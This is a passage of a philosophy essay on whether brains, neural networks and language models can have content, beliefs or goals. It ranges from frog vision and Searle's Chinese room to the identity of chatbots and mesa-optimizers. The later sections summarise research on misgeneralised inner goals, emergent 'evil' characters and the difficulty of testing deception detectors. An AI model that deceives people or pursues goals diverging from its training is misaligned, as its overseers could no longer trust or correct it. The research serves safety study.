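Millikan and Shea can accept much of this. They say that the signal has content because of its history or its role in a task, without claiming that it means anything to the cells that receive it. A heart, similarly, has a function without understanding it. McDowell is right that nothing in the optic nerve understands the signal. But to conclude that the signal has no literal content, he also has to assume that content needs something that understands it, which Millikan and Shea deny.

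Hornsby defends a similar view about people. She asks how a woman moves her hand when she wants to. Descartes thought that the woman's soul did it by moving a gland in the brain. But to move one thing by means of another, a person normally has to know how the second affects the first, and nobody moves her hand by working out what to do to a gland. Hornsby thinks the difficulty remains if we replace the soul with an event in the brain, since pieces of brain don't know how to move hands either. Her own answer is that the woman is simply able to move her hand.

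Hornsby expects physicalists to reply that brain events don't need to know how to move a hand, because they only cause it to move, as the wind moves a branch. She answers that nobody in such an account is moving a hand, so it can't explain what the woman does as an agent. Neuroscientists can still discover what has to happen in the woman's brain for her to be able to move her hand.

This is a reason not to replace the woman with her brain, but it doesn't show that her brain states have no content. Hornsby says we describe parts of a person only as if they had beliefs, much as she might say that her word processor believes she wants a capital letter after every full stop. But she also allows that scientists may posit states with representational content without giving them the kind of intentional content people's states have. So she can agree that an inner state represents an edge, as long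 as nobody treats this as a small version of a woman noticing an edge.

### A kind of explanation

In *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (2012), Zoe Drayson argued that "subpersonal" properly describes a kind of explanation. Philosophers often apply it instead to states in the head, calling some personal and others subpersonal, and then use the label to decide whether a state is conscious or can have content.

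When the woman recognises her aunt at the station, her memory of her aunt's face explains why she waves. The breakdown into a finder, a measurer, a store and a matcher is a subpersonal explanation of how she recognises her aunt. We would need a further argument to show that the two explanations are about different states, and another to show that one of these states lacks content.

Likewise, the frog's signal belongs in a subpersonal explanation whenever a physiologist uses it to explain how frogs catch flies. (A frog isn't a person, but McDowell makes the same distinction between a frog and its parts.) We can't infer from this alone whether the signal has content.

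### More than correlation and function

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argued that theories like Dretske's make representation too easy. De Sá Pereira agrees, and says that Dretske trivialises the concept by applying it even to bacteria. Burge thinks that psychologists already have a successful notion of representational content and that nobody can reduce it to biological function.

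One of Burge's reasons is that functioning well and being accurate are different. Suppose a frog uses one unit of energy to snap and gets 20 from a fly. On average, the frog gains energy by snapping if the chance of food is above 5 per cent. Selection could therefore favour a signal that, if it means "food", is usually wrong. Millikan can answer that the snapping system still achieves its function only when there is food, so false alarms count as failures even if the frog gains energy overall. This answer allows for error, but Burge would say that it explains only when the system is useful and doesn't explain accuracy.

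Burge holds that genuine perception requires what psychologists call constancy, the ability to keep track of the same property while its effects on the senses change. A friend walking away from you makes a smaller and smaller image in your eye, but you don't see her shrink. A single convexity-detecting fibre seems to fail this test. A 3-millimetre fly 18 centimetres away covers about 1 degree of the frog's view, and so does a 3-centimetre beetle 1.8 metres away. The fibre responds to the angle, so its response alone can't distinguish the fly from the beetle. A frog that combined this signal with information about distance, and snapped only at things of the right actual size, would do better. Burge could then say that the frog sees a small object nearby, although no single fibre represents one.

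In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle distinguished three ways of using intentional words. If I say that I am thirsty, I describe intrinsic intentionality, which I have regardless of what anyone else thinks. If I say that a French sentence means "I am thirsty", I describe derived intentionality, which depends on the people who use the sentence. If I say that my lawn is thirsty, I describe as-if intentionality, which Searle doesn't count as intentionality.

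Searle argued that an unconscious state can have intrinsic intentionality only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. A sleeping woman's belief about Paris qualifies, but the workings of an optic nerve don't. His reason was that we always think of things under some aspect, so someone may want water without wanting H₂O. He thought that only the possibility of a conscious thought could settle which of these the person wanted, and that no facts about behaviour or nerve cells could do so.

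The dispute over whether the frog's signal represents flies, food or specks gives Searle some support, since biologists know a great deal about frogs and still can't settle it. But it isn't clear that consciousness would settle it either. If the frog consciously sees something when the signal occurs, we can still ask whether it sees it as food or as a dark speck. Searle would say that the frog's experience has one of these contents even if we can't find out which, but a defender of Millikan could say the same about the signal.

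### Does the signal work as a representation?

William Ramsey makes a different objection in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He thinks we should ask whether representing is part of how a state works before asking what it represents. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and fires the bullet. The pin's movement correlates with the trigger pull, and the pin's function is to pass on the effect of that pull. But we don't need to say that the pin represents the trigger, because it is just a link in a chain of causes.

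The frog's signal may be the same kind of link as the firing pin in a gun. When an insect passes, the fibres fire and the frog snaps. We can also say that the signal means "food", but Ramsey would ask what this adds to the explanation. Shea would answer that it helps explain why snapping usually works. This is reasonable, but the gun's designer could also say that the pin works because its movement matches the trigger's.

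Ramsey is more sympathetic to inner models, which an animal uses in place of the things they model. The frog's eye provides only a faint hint of such a model. Lettvin and colleagues found that some edge-detecting fibres stay weakly active for at least a minute after the lights go out, but only if an edge was in view beforehand. This activity would meet Ramsey's demand only if the frog's brain used it as a substitute for the edge.

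A better example comes from the rat's hippocampus, where some cells fire when the rat is in particular places. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported that, just before a rat set off for a place it remembered, these cells fired in brief sequences that traced a path there. The rat was still at the start, so its current position can't explain the whole sequence. If the rat uses the sequence to choose its route, the sequence works rather like a finger moving over a map. The sequence can also be wrong, for example if someone has blocked the path.

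Egan thinks that we can describe such mechanisms fully without mentioning what they represent. She argues in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) that a computational theory describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. Scientists then add a "gloss" about content to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. A physiologist can say that the frog's signal means "small dark moving thing", and an ecologist that it means "food", and neither has to be wrong, because they are answering different questions.

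Egan's view explains why philosophers have found it so hard to choose a column of the table. But it also makes error depend on the gloss. A frog that swallows a bead goes hungry regardless of what scientists want to explain, which suggests that something in the frog went wrong. Egan can accept that the frog failed to get food but deny that its signal was false unless someone has given the signal a content.

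Scientists seem unsure what they mean by "represent". In 2023 Luis Favela and Edouard Machery published a survey of 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, who judged descriptions of how a brain responded to things. They were uncertain which responses counted as representations, and preferred to say just what caused the brain activity. Favela and Machery argued again in 2025 that the concept is unclear. This uncertainty supports Ramsey's demand that scientists say what the word adds to their explanations. It doesn't show that rats have no inner maps, since people can be vague about a word that applies to something real.

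The frog's signal and the rat's sequence don't do equally well on the tests, most of which don't require anything inside the animal to understand the state.

| Whose test | What the state must do | Frog's signal | Rat's sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Have the function of indicating something | Passes, though what it indicates is disputed | Fits badly, since the rat isn't yet on the path |
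| Millikan | Have guided past successes that depended on its matching the world | Passes, and means "food" | Passes if rats got where they were going because it matched a real route |
| Shea | Have a relation to the world that explains how the system performs its task | Passes, and probably means "food" | Passes if its match with the layout explains how rats reach their goals |
| Burge, for perception | Belong to a system that tracks the same property as its effects on the senses change | Fails if we consider one fibre alone | Does not apply, because planning a route isn't perceiving it |
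| Searle | Be able to become conscious | Fails | Fails, unless it could become a conscious thought of the route |
| Ramsey | Stand in for something in the way the system works | Probably fails | Passes if the rat uses it to choose a route |
| McDowell | Belong to the animal as a whole, since its parts have content only as if | Fails, though the frog is informed | Fails, though the rat may know the way |
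| Egan | Have a description in terms of content that helps scientists explain an ability | Passes, with a content that depends on what they are explaining | Passes in the same way |

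## Does the objection apply to whole machines?

Bennett and Hacker think it is a mistake to say that a computer thinks, but a different mistake from saying that a brain does. A computer isn't part of an animal, so saying that it thinks doesn't attribute to a part what belongs to the whole. They add that a scientist who takes the brain to be a computer, and then says that it thinks, makes two mistakes.

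Bennett and Hacker regard it as just a way of talking when people say that computers remember and calculate, or joke that a slow one is thinking things over. We can store information in a computer, but we can also store it in a filing cabinet, which doesn't remember anything. To calculate in the literal sense, someone has to grasp a range of concepts, follow rules that she knows and understand the operations, and they say computers "do not and cannot" do these things.

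### Slide rules and language models

Their best example is the slide rule, whose numbers are spaced according to their logarithms. On a scale a metre long, the 2 is 30.1 centimetres from the start and the 3 is 47.7. To multiply 2 by 3, an engineer slides one strip along the other so that these lengths lie end to end. They add up to 77.8 centimetres, where she finds the 6. The same setting works for 20 times 30, but she has to work out for herself that the answer is 600. The slide rule gives her a result, but it would be odd to say that it calculated anything.

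A language model, a program trained to continue text, is a harder case. Current models can multiply 17 by 24 and set out the steps, find a mistake in a pupil's working, and point out that a homework problem calls for division. When a child does these things, her teacher says that she understands multiplication. Bennett and Hacker hold that words like "understand" get their meaning from behaviour, so they need to explain what the model's behaviour lacks.

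They could say that producing text isn't the right kind of behaviour, since a child who can multiply also does things like check her change in a shop. Shanahan (2024) opens *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* with Wittgenstein's remark about what behaves like a living human being, and asks whether it could ever make sense to apply the concept of consciousness to conversational programs. But the remark fits pain better than arithmetic, because people show pain by groaning and limping but can show a grasp of multiplication entirely in writing, as pupils do in exams.

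Critics also say the performance of language models is too patchy. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy. They imagine a student who does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would start to suspect that the student had cheated or memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model fails on a slightly altered version of a problem it normally solves, we have some reason to doubt that it understood the original.

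Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be good evidence, but warn that failures may have other causes. Language models became known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive that word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so the mistake has more to do with the form of the input than with an inability to count. People make predictable mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although Noah took them.

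The robustness strategy can't show that machines cannot understand. If failing a test is evidence against understanding, passing it should be evidence for it, so whether a machine understands is an empirical question.

### McCarthy's little minds

The computer scientist John McCarthy took nearly the opposite view from Bennett and Hacker in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that we can legitimately ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Its legitimacy is easiest to check when we know how the machine is built, as with a thermostat, but ascriptions are most useful when we don't.

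In McCarthy's example, someone says that a machine knows he wants a reservation to Boston and could give it to him, "but it won't". If he said this about a clerk, we would gather that there were seats left and that repeating the request would not help. We may learn the same if the machine is a booking program that has recorded the request and found a seat but has a rule against selling it.

McCarthy thought that even someone with a complete listing of a program might need such words. She usually can't observe the program's current state, and simulating its interactions with the world might be a billion times too slow. The words can also help her find a fault. If a program keeps sending a customer's parcels to his old address, she can guess that it has a false belief about where he lives, then look for where the code stores that belief.

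McCarthy admitted that mental descriptions are rougher than the other levels at which engineers describe computers. A programmer can ignore the transistors, because the values of her variables determine what the program will do next. Nobody can predict a person that completely from his beliefs and wants. McCarthy suggested that some mental concepts have a definite meaning only within an approximate theory. He compared them with the claims of two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One says the pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and the other blames how he placed his weight. They can settle this by watching a film, because they share a theory of skiing. They don't need to work out what else would have been different if he had bent his knees.

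The main disagreement with Bennett and Hacker is about whether mental concepts must be ascribed together. McCarthy wanted to ascribe them one at a time, because the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds". He refused to try to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X", and the objection that nothing calculates unless it also grasps concepts has that form. In people these abilities mostly occur together, so we have rarely had to decide whether one can be ascribed without the others. McCarthy's policy works well for the booking program, because we can say which information "knows" is meant to convey. It works badly if listeners assume that other mental concepts apply too, for example by concluding that a program that "won't" sell the seat is being spiteful.

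### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. One of his targets was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In Searle's example of such a story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a reader will say that he didn't, and the program could give the same answer.

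Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass other symbols out. He doesn't know that he has been given a story and questions about it, or that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does what a computer would do if the rules were its program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

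Searle's critics said that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. They argued that the whole system understands the story, even though the man doesn't. Searle named this the systems reply.

Bennett and Hacker warn us not to credit a part with what belongs to the whole. According to the systems reply, it is also a mistake to conclude that the whole lacks something because one of its parts does. A Chinese woman understands Chinese, though no nerve cell in her head does. The man in the room does the job of a computer's processor, and a defender of strong AI needn't say that the processor understands anything by itself. So the systems reply is a good answer to the argument as Searle first put it.

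Searle answered by changing the example so that the man memorises the rules and all the symbols, does the work in his head and leaves the room. Everything in the system is then inside him. He argued that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, so the system can't either, because it is "just a part of him".

This answer also needs the principle that if a man doesn't understand something, no part of him does. Bennett and Hacker would agree. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, since a kidney stone can be round although the man isn't. A defender of the systems reply can say that the memorised program is a second system in the same body, and that it understands Chinese while the man understands only English.

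Searle replied that the two systems are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggles follow which. Suppose someone hands the man a note in Chinese saying that his coat is on fire. He writes an alarmed reply in Chinese but does nothing about his coat. This shows only that nothing connects the program to his arms and legs, since a paralysed Chinese speaker would understand the note and still be unable to put out the fire.

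Searle also complained that his critics' only reason to believe in the second system was that its answers were right, when he had invented the example to show that right answers aren't enough. He thought their reasoning would put minds everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes his remark that at some level of description even his stomach processes information. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that any information processing amounts to thought. But a defender of the systems reply can also require abilities that stomachs lack, such as answering unexpected questions about hamburgers.

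Searle accepted that machines can think, because he counted the brain as a machine, but he said that only machines with the brain's causal powers could do so. He agreed with Bennett and Hacker that computers don't think, but disagreed with their claim that brains don't either.

### Belief without a mind

Some philosophers now try to describe language models without first deciding whether they have minds. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to keep a log of an AI system's propositional attitudes. He thinks knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition, such as "there will be a war", could be the system's goal or only its prediction.

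Many people think only something with a mind can believe or desire anything, and it is controversial whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers therefore introduces "generalized propositional attitudes", a wider class that includes a machine's models and goals, and even a mouse's inner map of places. Bennett and Hacker could accept this as a new concept. An engineer who finds that a system has a war as its goal can switch it off without deciding whether it really wants one. But she can't draw all the usual conclusions, for example that it would be bad for the system not to get what it "wants".

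In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) are interested in conclusions of that kind, so they ask about belief and desire in the ordinary sense. They concentrate on language agents, programs that combine a language model with files recording observations, plans and goals. Joon Sung Park and colleagues put several such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This agent met every resident, invited them all and asked what they would like to do at the party.

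Whether the agent wanted a party depends on the theory of desire:

| Theory | What belief or desire requires | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tendencies to act and to form further states, such as doing what would bring about a party if one's beliefs were true | It has beliefs and desires |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as rational, given those beliefs and desires | It has them, since little else explains all those conversations |
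| Wide dispositionalism | Tendencies to have conscious experiences as well | At most a borderline believer, if it isn't conscious |
| Hedonic theory of desire | A tendency to feel pleasure when one seems to get the thing | No desires, if it can't feel anything |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss representationalism, the view that belief depends more on what goes on inside the believer, which they say is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind. They conclude that almost all the theories they consider allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. This conclusion is important for anyone who already accepts one of those theories. It won't persuade Bennett and Hacker, who would say that a theory is wrong if it implies that a program has desires.

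Some philosophers also defend language models without such files. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that these models meet key conditions from several theories of representation, including the kind philosophers apply to the frog's eye. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, a chatbot that prints "The bridge is closed" hasn't told us that the bridge is closed, though we might still learn this from the output, as we learn a tree's age from its rings.

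Grzankowski and colleagues defend a compromise: when we describe language models as having undemanding mental states, such as belief or knowledge, we may take the descriptions as correct unless we find a reason not to. They recommend much more caution about consciousness. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who said that if we had written to a pen-pal all our lives, we wouldn't need to see him to infer that he had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to treat a machine pen-pal differently. This is a reasonable rule for weighing evidence, but it applies only if the descriptions make sense, which Bennett and Hacker dispute.

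Such descriptions may sound natural partly because AI researchers and brain scientists have borrowed each other's words. Luciano Floridi and Anna Christina Nobre argued in 2024 that AI researchers now describe computers in psychological terms, while brain scientists describe brains as if they were computers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest that seeing human qualities in machines can lead us to see people as machines. This borrowing can also lead to circular arguments, for example that computers remember things because they store information as brains do, and that brains store information because they work like computers. But a borrowed word can acquire an exact meaning, as "attention" has in language models, where it refers to a particular calculation.

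### What does "the AI" name?

All these arguments are about whether something believes or understands, but it is often unclear what that something is. In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) considers the sentence "The AI is afraid that it will be shut down." Before asking about fear, he asks which physical process "the AI" refers to, and when that process begins and ends. A model, a database, some tools and a cloud service may together produce one smooth conversation. He compares the person who then speaks of "the AI" with Ryle's visitor, who has seen the colleges and libraries but still asks where the university is. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that "the AI" refers to nothing. Universities exist and can do things, such as raise their fees, so "the AI" could also refer to an organised whole, as long as we say which one we mean.

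In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates that philosophers have proposed. We can use an example to compare them. A woman tells a chatbot that her sister Marta is allergic to nuts. Three messages later she asks for a cake recipe, and the chatbot suggests one without almonds because of Marta's allergy. Suppose we say, "The AI knows that Marta is allergic to nuts," using "knows" in an undemanding sense.

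| What "the AI" names | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|
| The model, meaning the stored weights | No. The conversation hasn't changed them, and the same weights suggest almond cake to other people |
| The copy running on particular chips | At most for a moment. Other machines may handle her next message, and these chips may be serving other people too |
| The model as it runs in this conversation | Yes. It used what she said |
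| The character it plays | It depends on the character. If she asks it to play a sea captain who has never heard of her family, the captain doesn't know |
| The larger system, with tools and a memory file | Yes, and next week as well if the system has saved a note that it can look up |

The answers are different for "The AI knows that Paris is the capital of France", because the model has that information in every conversation. Chalmers says that a neural network's weights would encode lasting attitudes like this one, and its activations would encode those active at a particular moment.

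So the objection about parts and wholes can apply to machines. If the chatbot remembers Marta's allergy next week only because of the note, someone who says that the model knows about it has credited a part with what is true only of the system. Similarly, if anything in Smallville believes that the party is on Valentine's Day, it is the agent, whose file contains that sentence, not the language model that serves all the agents. Bennett and Hacker are right that a computer isn't part of an animal, but people often use "the AI" for a part of a larger machine.

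In an abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that we talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model as what we talk to because it is abstract, doesn't change as we talk to it, and behaves so differently in different conversations. He rejects the hardware because one step of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this with an online shopping cart, which is real even though it is maintained by many machines. Congdon (2025) complains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concentrates on such mechanics and leaves out experience.

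Chalmers calls his candidate a thread. A service may switch models halfway through a conversation, and the thread continues as long as each model takes over the conversation from the one before. If the switch happened between the message about Marta and the request for a recipe, the same thread would know about her allergy throughout.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing of the right kind lasts through a conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes him as saying that each step is a separate event and that the lasting companion is an illusion. In his view, only the written record continues through the conversation.

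Beckmann and Butlin answer that more than the words carries over. As a model processes each piece of text, it stores the results and uses them in later attention calculations. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st piece of text uses 8 × 80 × 100, or 64,000, links to earlier pieces, each carrying 128 numbers. They think these links are a reason to prefer a run of a single model to Chalmers's thread. On their view, if the service switched models before the recipe, a second thing would have learned about Marta from the record. But Birch could point out that a fresh copy of the first model could work out essentially the same numbers again from the text, so it is doubtful whether the stored numbers add much to the written record and the weights.

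Keeling and Street place the character in the exchange between the user and the model, so for them it doesn't matter how many machines or models take part. They think it is at least plausible that such a character has beliefs, because we can't efficiently predict the conversation without attributing beliefs to the character. They admit that this doesn't hold for all characters. When Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, it helps to know that the queen is intolerant. But we can explain the game more simply by what Roberta and the other player think, so the queen doesn't have a mind of her own.

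The sea captain seems more like the queen, since we can explain his ignorance by the user's request and the model's tendency to do as she asks. A chatbot's usual character is a better candidate. Beckmann and Butlin describe how training shapes a helpful assistant character, and how further training on the narrow task of writing insecure code can give a model a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. A character that appears in all of a model's conversations might literally be dishonest, even though it couldn't know about Marta.

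Safety researchers need to know which of these things they are testing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses attempts to detect when an AI system is trying to deceive someone. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive. It has been hard to make the usual helpful character deceive anyone, so they often put the model in a fictional situation that encourages deception. The character it plays then intends to deceive, but the model may only be following an instruction to play a part. A detector that passes a test using these examples may have learned to detect acting.

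## When is it justified to say that part of a neural network has a goal?

Suppose engineers train a neural network to steer a warehouse robot to its charging dock, and the dock is always beside a window during training. Someone who then says the network has the goal of reaching the dock could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it means here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded X | The engineers' scoring rule gave points for reaching the dock | The scoring rule |
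| The whole network behaves as if it pursues X | The robot gets to the dock from many starting points and around new obstacles | Tests that separate X from whatever usually goes with it, such as moving the dock away from the window |
| A state inside represents X and guides behaviour | Some pattern of activity stands for the dock's position, and the robot goes there because of it | Changing the pattern and finding that the robot goes where the new pattern points |
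| A component itself pursues X | One part of the network works to get the robot to the dock | Signs that this part registers how far off the dock is and changes its own output to close the gap, even when its usual means fail |

The claim about training is the easiest to check but the least informative. Training rewarded the robot for reaching the dock, but if the engineers move the dock away from the window and the robot still drives to the window, the network behaves as if its goal were to reach the window. Pinker warned about a similar gap between the goals of genes and those of people.

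Bennett and Hacker object to attributing to a part psychological traits that belong only to the whole. Their objection applies most directly to the claim that a component of a network has a goal. A state in the network can represent the dock without being an agent that steers toward it.

### Mesa-optimizers

The worry that training might produce inner goals took its present form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguished being optimized for something from optimizing for it. When programmers train a network to label pictures, the training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings for ones that produce few errors. The finished network usually isn't an optimizer, because it turns a picture into a label without searching.

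Training could, however, produce a network that does its own searching, by considering several plans and choosing one that does well by some standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the training procedure the base optimizer. The network's standard might differ from the one used in training. Our robot's network, for example, might plan routes to the window rather than to the dock, and nobody would notice until the dock was moved away from the window. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the two standards agree inner alignment.

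Calling a network a mesa-optimizer means claiming that something inside it represents an objective and that the network uses that objective to select its plans. Good behaviour isn't enough to show this, since a network that steers to a dock might be following a large store of memorised turns. The term applies to the trained network as a whole, so it doesn't imply that any component pursues the objective.

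### A network that plans its moves

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being programmed to plan. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for removing a box from a target and 0.1 for every step.

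There were already signs that it did. Its solve rate rose by 4.7 per cent when it received the opening position ten times before it had to move. Researchers had also predicted where the boxes would go by using probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity.

A successful probe shows only that the network contains the information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's behavior changes.

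Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. They identified 59 of these as path channels. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the network will push it right. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, the "box down" channels have high numbers at the first two squares of its path, and the "box right" channels have them at the next two.

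Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and, much later, to push another box down from the same square.

The network builds a path from both ends. Short segments appear next to the boxes and the targets, and the network's weights extend them one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights that continue a path straight are larger than those that turn a corner, so a path usually goes straight until something stops it.

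Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels. These spread back along a path that has hit a wall and erase its last few squares, and another route can then replace it. If a box has two good routes, each suppresses the other, and soon only the slightly stronger one remains.

### What the interventions showed

To test whether the network relied on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information these channels carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute it from its current view of the board, but its solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered the solve rate by only 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent.

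The researchers also edited channels to change the move the network was about to make. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits based on a probe. The difference was much larger for the channels that carry the player's own path, at 53.2 per cent against 20.7. According to the researchers, the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely vary along with the plan.

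The best score, 99.7 per cent, came from channels near the output that hold only the next move. Editing these channels changes that move, but it doesn't show that the network had planned a route.

An experiment on backtracking is better evidence of planning. In one large level, the path growing back from the target ran into a wall, and the network dropped it and found another. When the researchers forced the negative numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the first path and drew it straight through the wall. They made the same change at many other moments, from 512 levels, when the network was about to drop part of a path. The network kept that part in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent in the channels for moves coming soon.

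Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer because it plans and has learned a standard of value that differs from the training reward. Training penalised every step, so it favoured short solutions. Yet the activity in the path channels doesn't weaken as a path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because it takes less time to draw.

They checked this with a level that had one route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they started the network with both routes already drawn except for the last two squares before the target on each, it took the longer one. When they left three squares to draw on the longer route and two on the shorter, it took the shorter. If the network had been comparing lengths, it should have taken the shorter route both times.

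This account of the network is incomplete. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. They found similar channels and mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately, but all of them had the same design and played the same game.

### Planned words

Language models are harder to analyze, but there is some evidence that they plan too. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers look for signs that a model has prepared a later word before it writes the earlier ones.

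Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a strict standard for planning. An internal state must cause the model both to write a particular word later and to write something suitable before it. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already have a state that represents Austin, but that state probably doesn't cause it to write "is" next, because "is" would be right whatever the capital was called. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires the state to affect the words in between.

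In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tests, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer "accountant" requires "an". The smallest models in the Qwen-3 family, with up to 1.7 billion adjustable settings, always wrote "a". The 14-billion version got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. It did worse on these cases when the researchers switched off its internal features for the planned word. Where models had failed, making the same features five times stronger greatly improved their results.

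These models seldom planned far ahead when they completed rhyming couplets, but Jack Lindsey and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku did plan ahead. Given a line that ended in "grab it", it had an internal state representing "rabbit" before it wrote the next line. Changing that state changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that probes can mislead us about whether part of a network has a goal. They gave models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break. The probes did well on the largest models in all three model families tested. When Ma and Rui replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme, up to 63 per cent of the second lines switched to the new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none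 did in the other models, because they still relied on the last word of the first line.

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, parts that move information from one token to another. These heads move information about the rhyme sound to the line break. This is a good example of an inner state that represents an outcome and guides behaviour towards it, though the outcome is only a rhyme one line away. But it gives us no reason to say that any of the heads is trying to rhyme.

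### Whose goal is it?

A network can also represent someone else's goal. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained models to predict the movements of agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order. The training data didn't include labels for where the agents were going, but simple probes could decode an agent's current subgoal from the model's activity, with more confidence as the agent's movements gave more evidence of where it was heading.

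This looks more like a belief about the agent than a goal of the model's own. Chalmers wants researchers to log this kind of difference.

For each subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a small controller that altered the activity in one layer of the model. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the model itself steered an agent through locations in new orders and in longer sequences than any in its training. The probes could detect the subgoal through to the last layer, but the controllers worked best near the middle. The result shows that a state that served to predict an agent's movements can be turned into one that directs them. It doesn't show that the model was pursuing anything beforehand, because the researchers had trained the controllers to produce this behaviour.

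How a system represents its surroundings also matters. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids towards a marked square. They trained a probe to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid, which was imprecise but usually put the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available according to the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent made sense on that map. Some of these would fit the map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that a system has no goal just because it goes the wrong way.

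The behaviour also suggested that something besides the marked square attracted the model. When the researchers added a useless key to a grid with two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs. They suspect it had learned from its training data that keys are worth having in games.

The evidence about the model's inner states is weaker. Changing the activity in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, didn't change the model's moves. The researchers could change the moves only by altering all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. So we don't yet know whether the model used the map that the probes read.

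### Can we read a goal from the weights?

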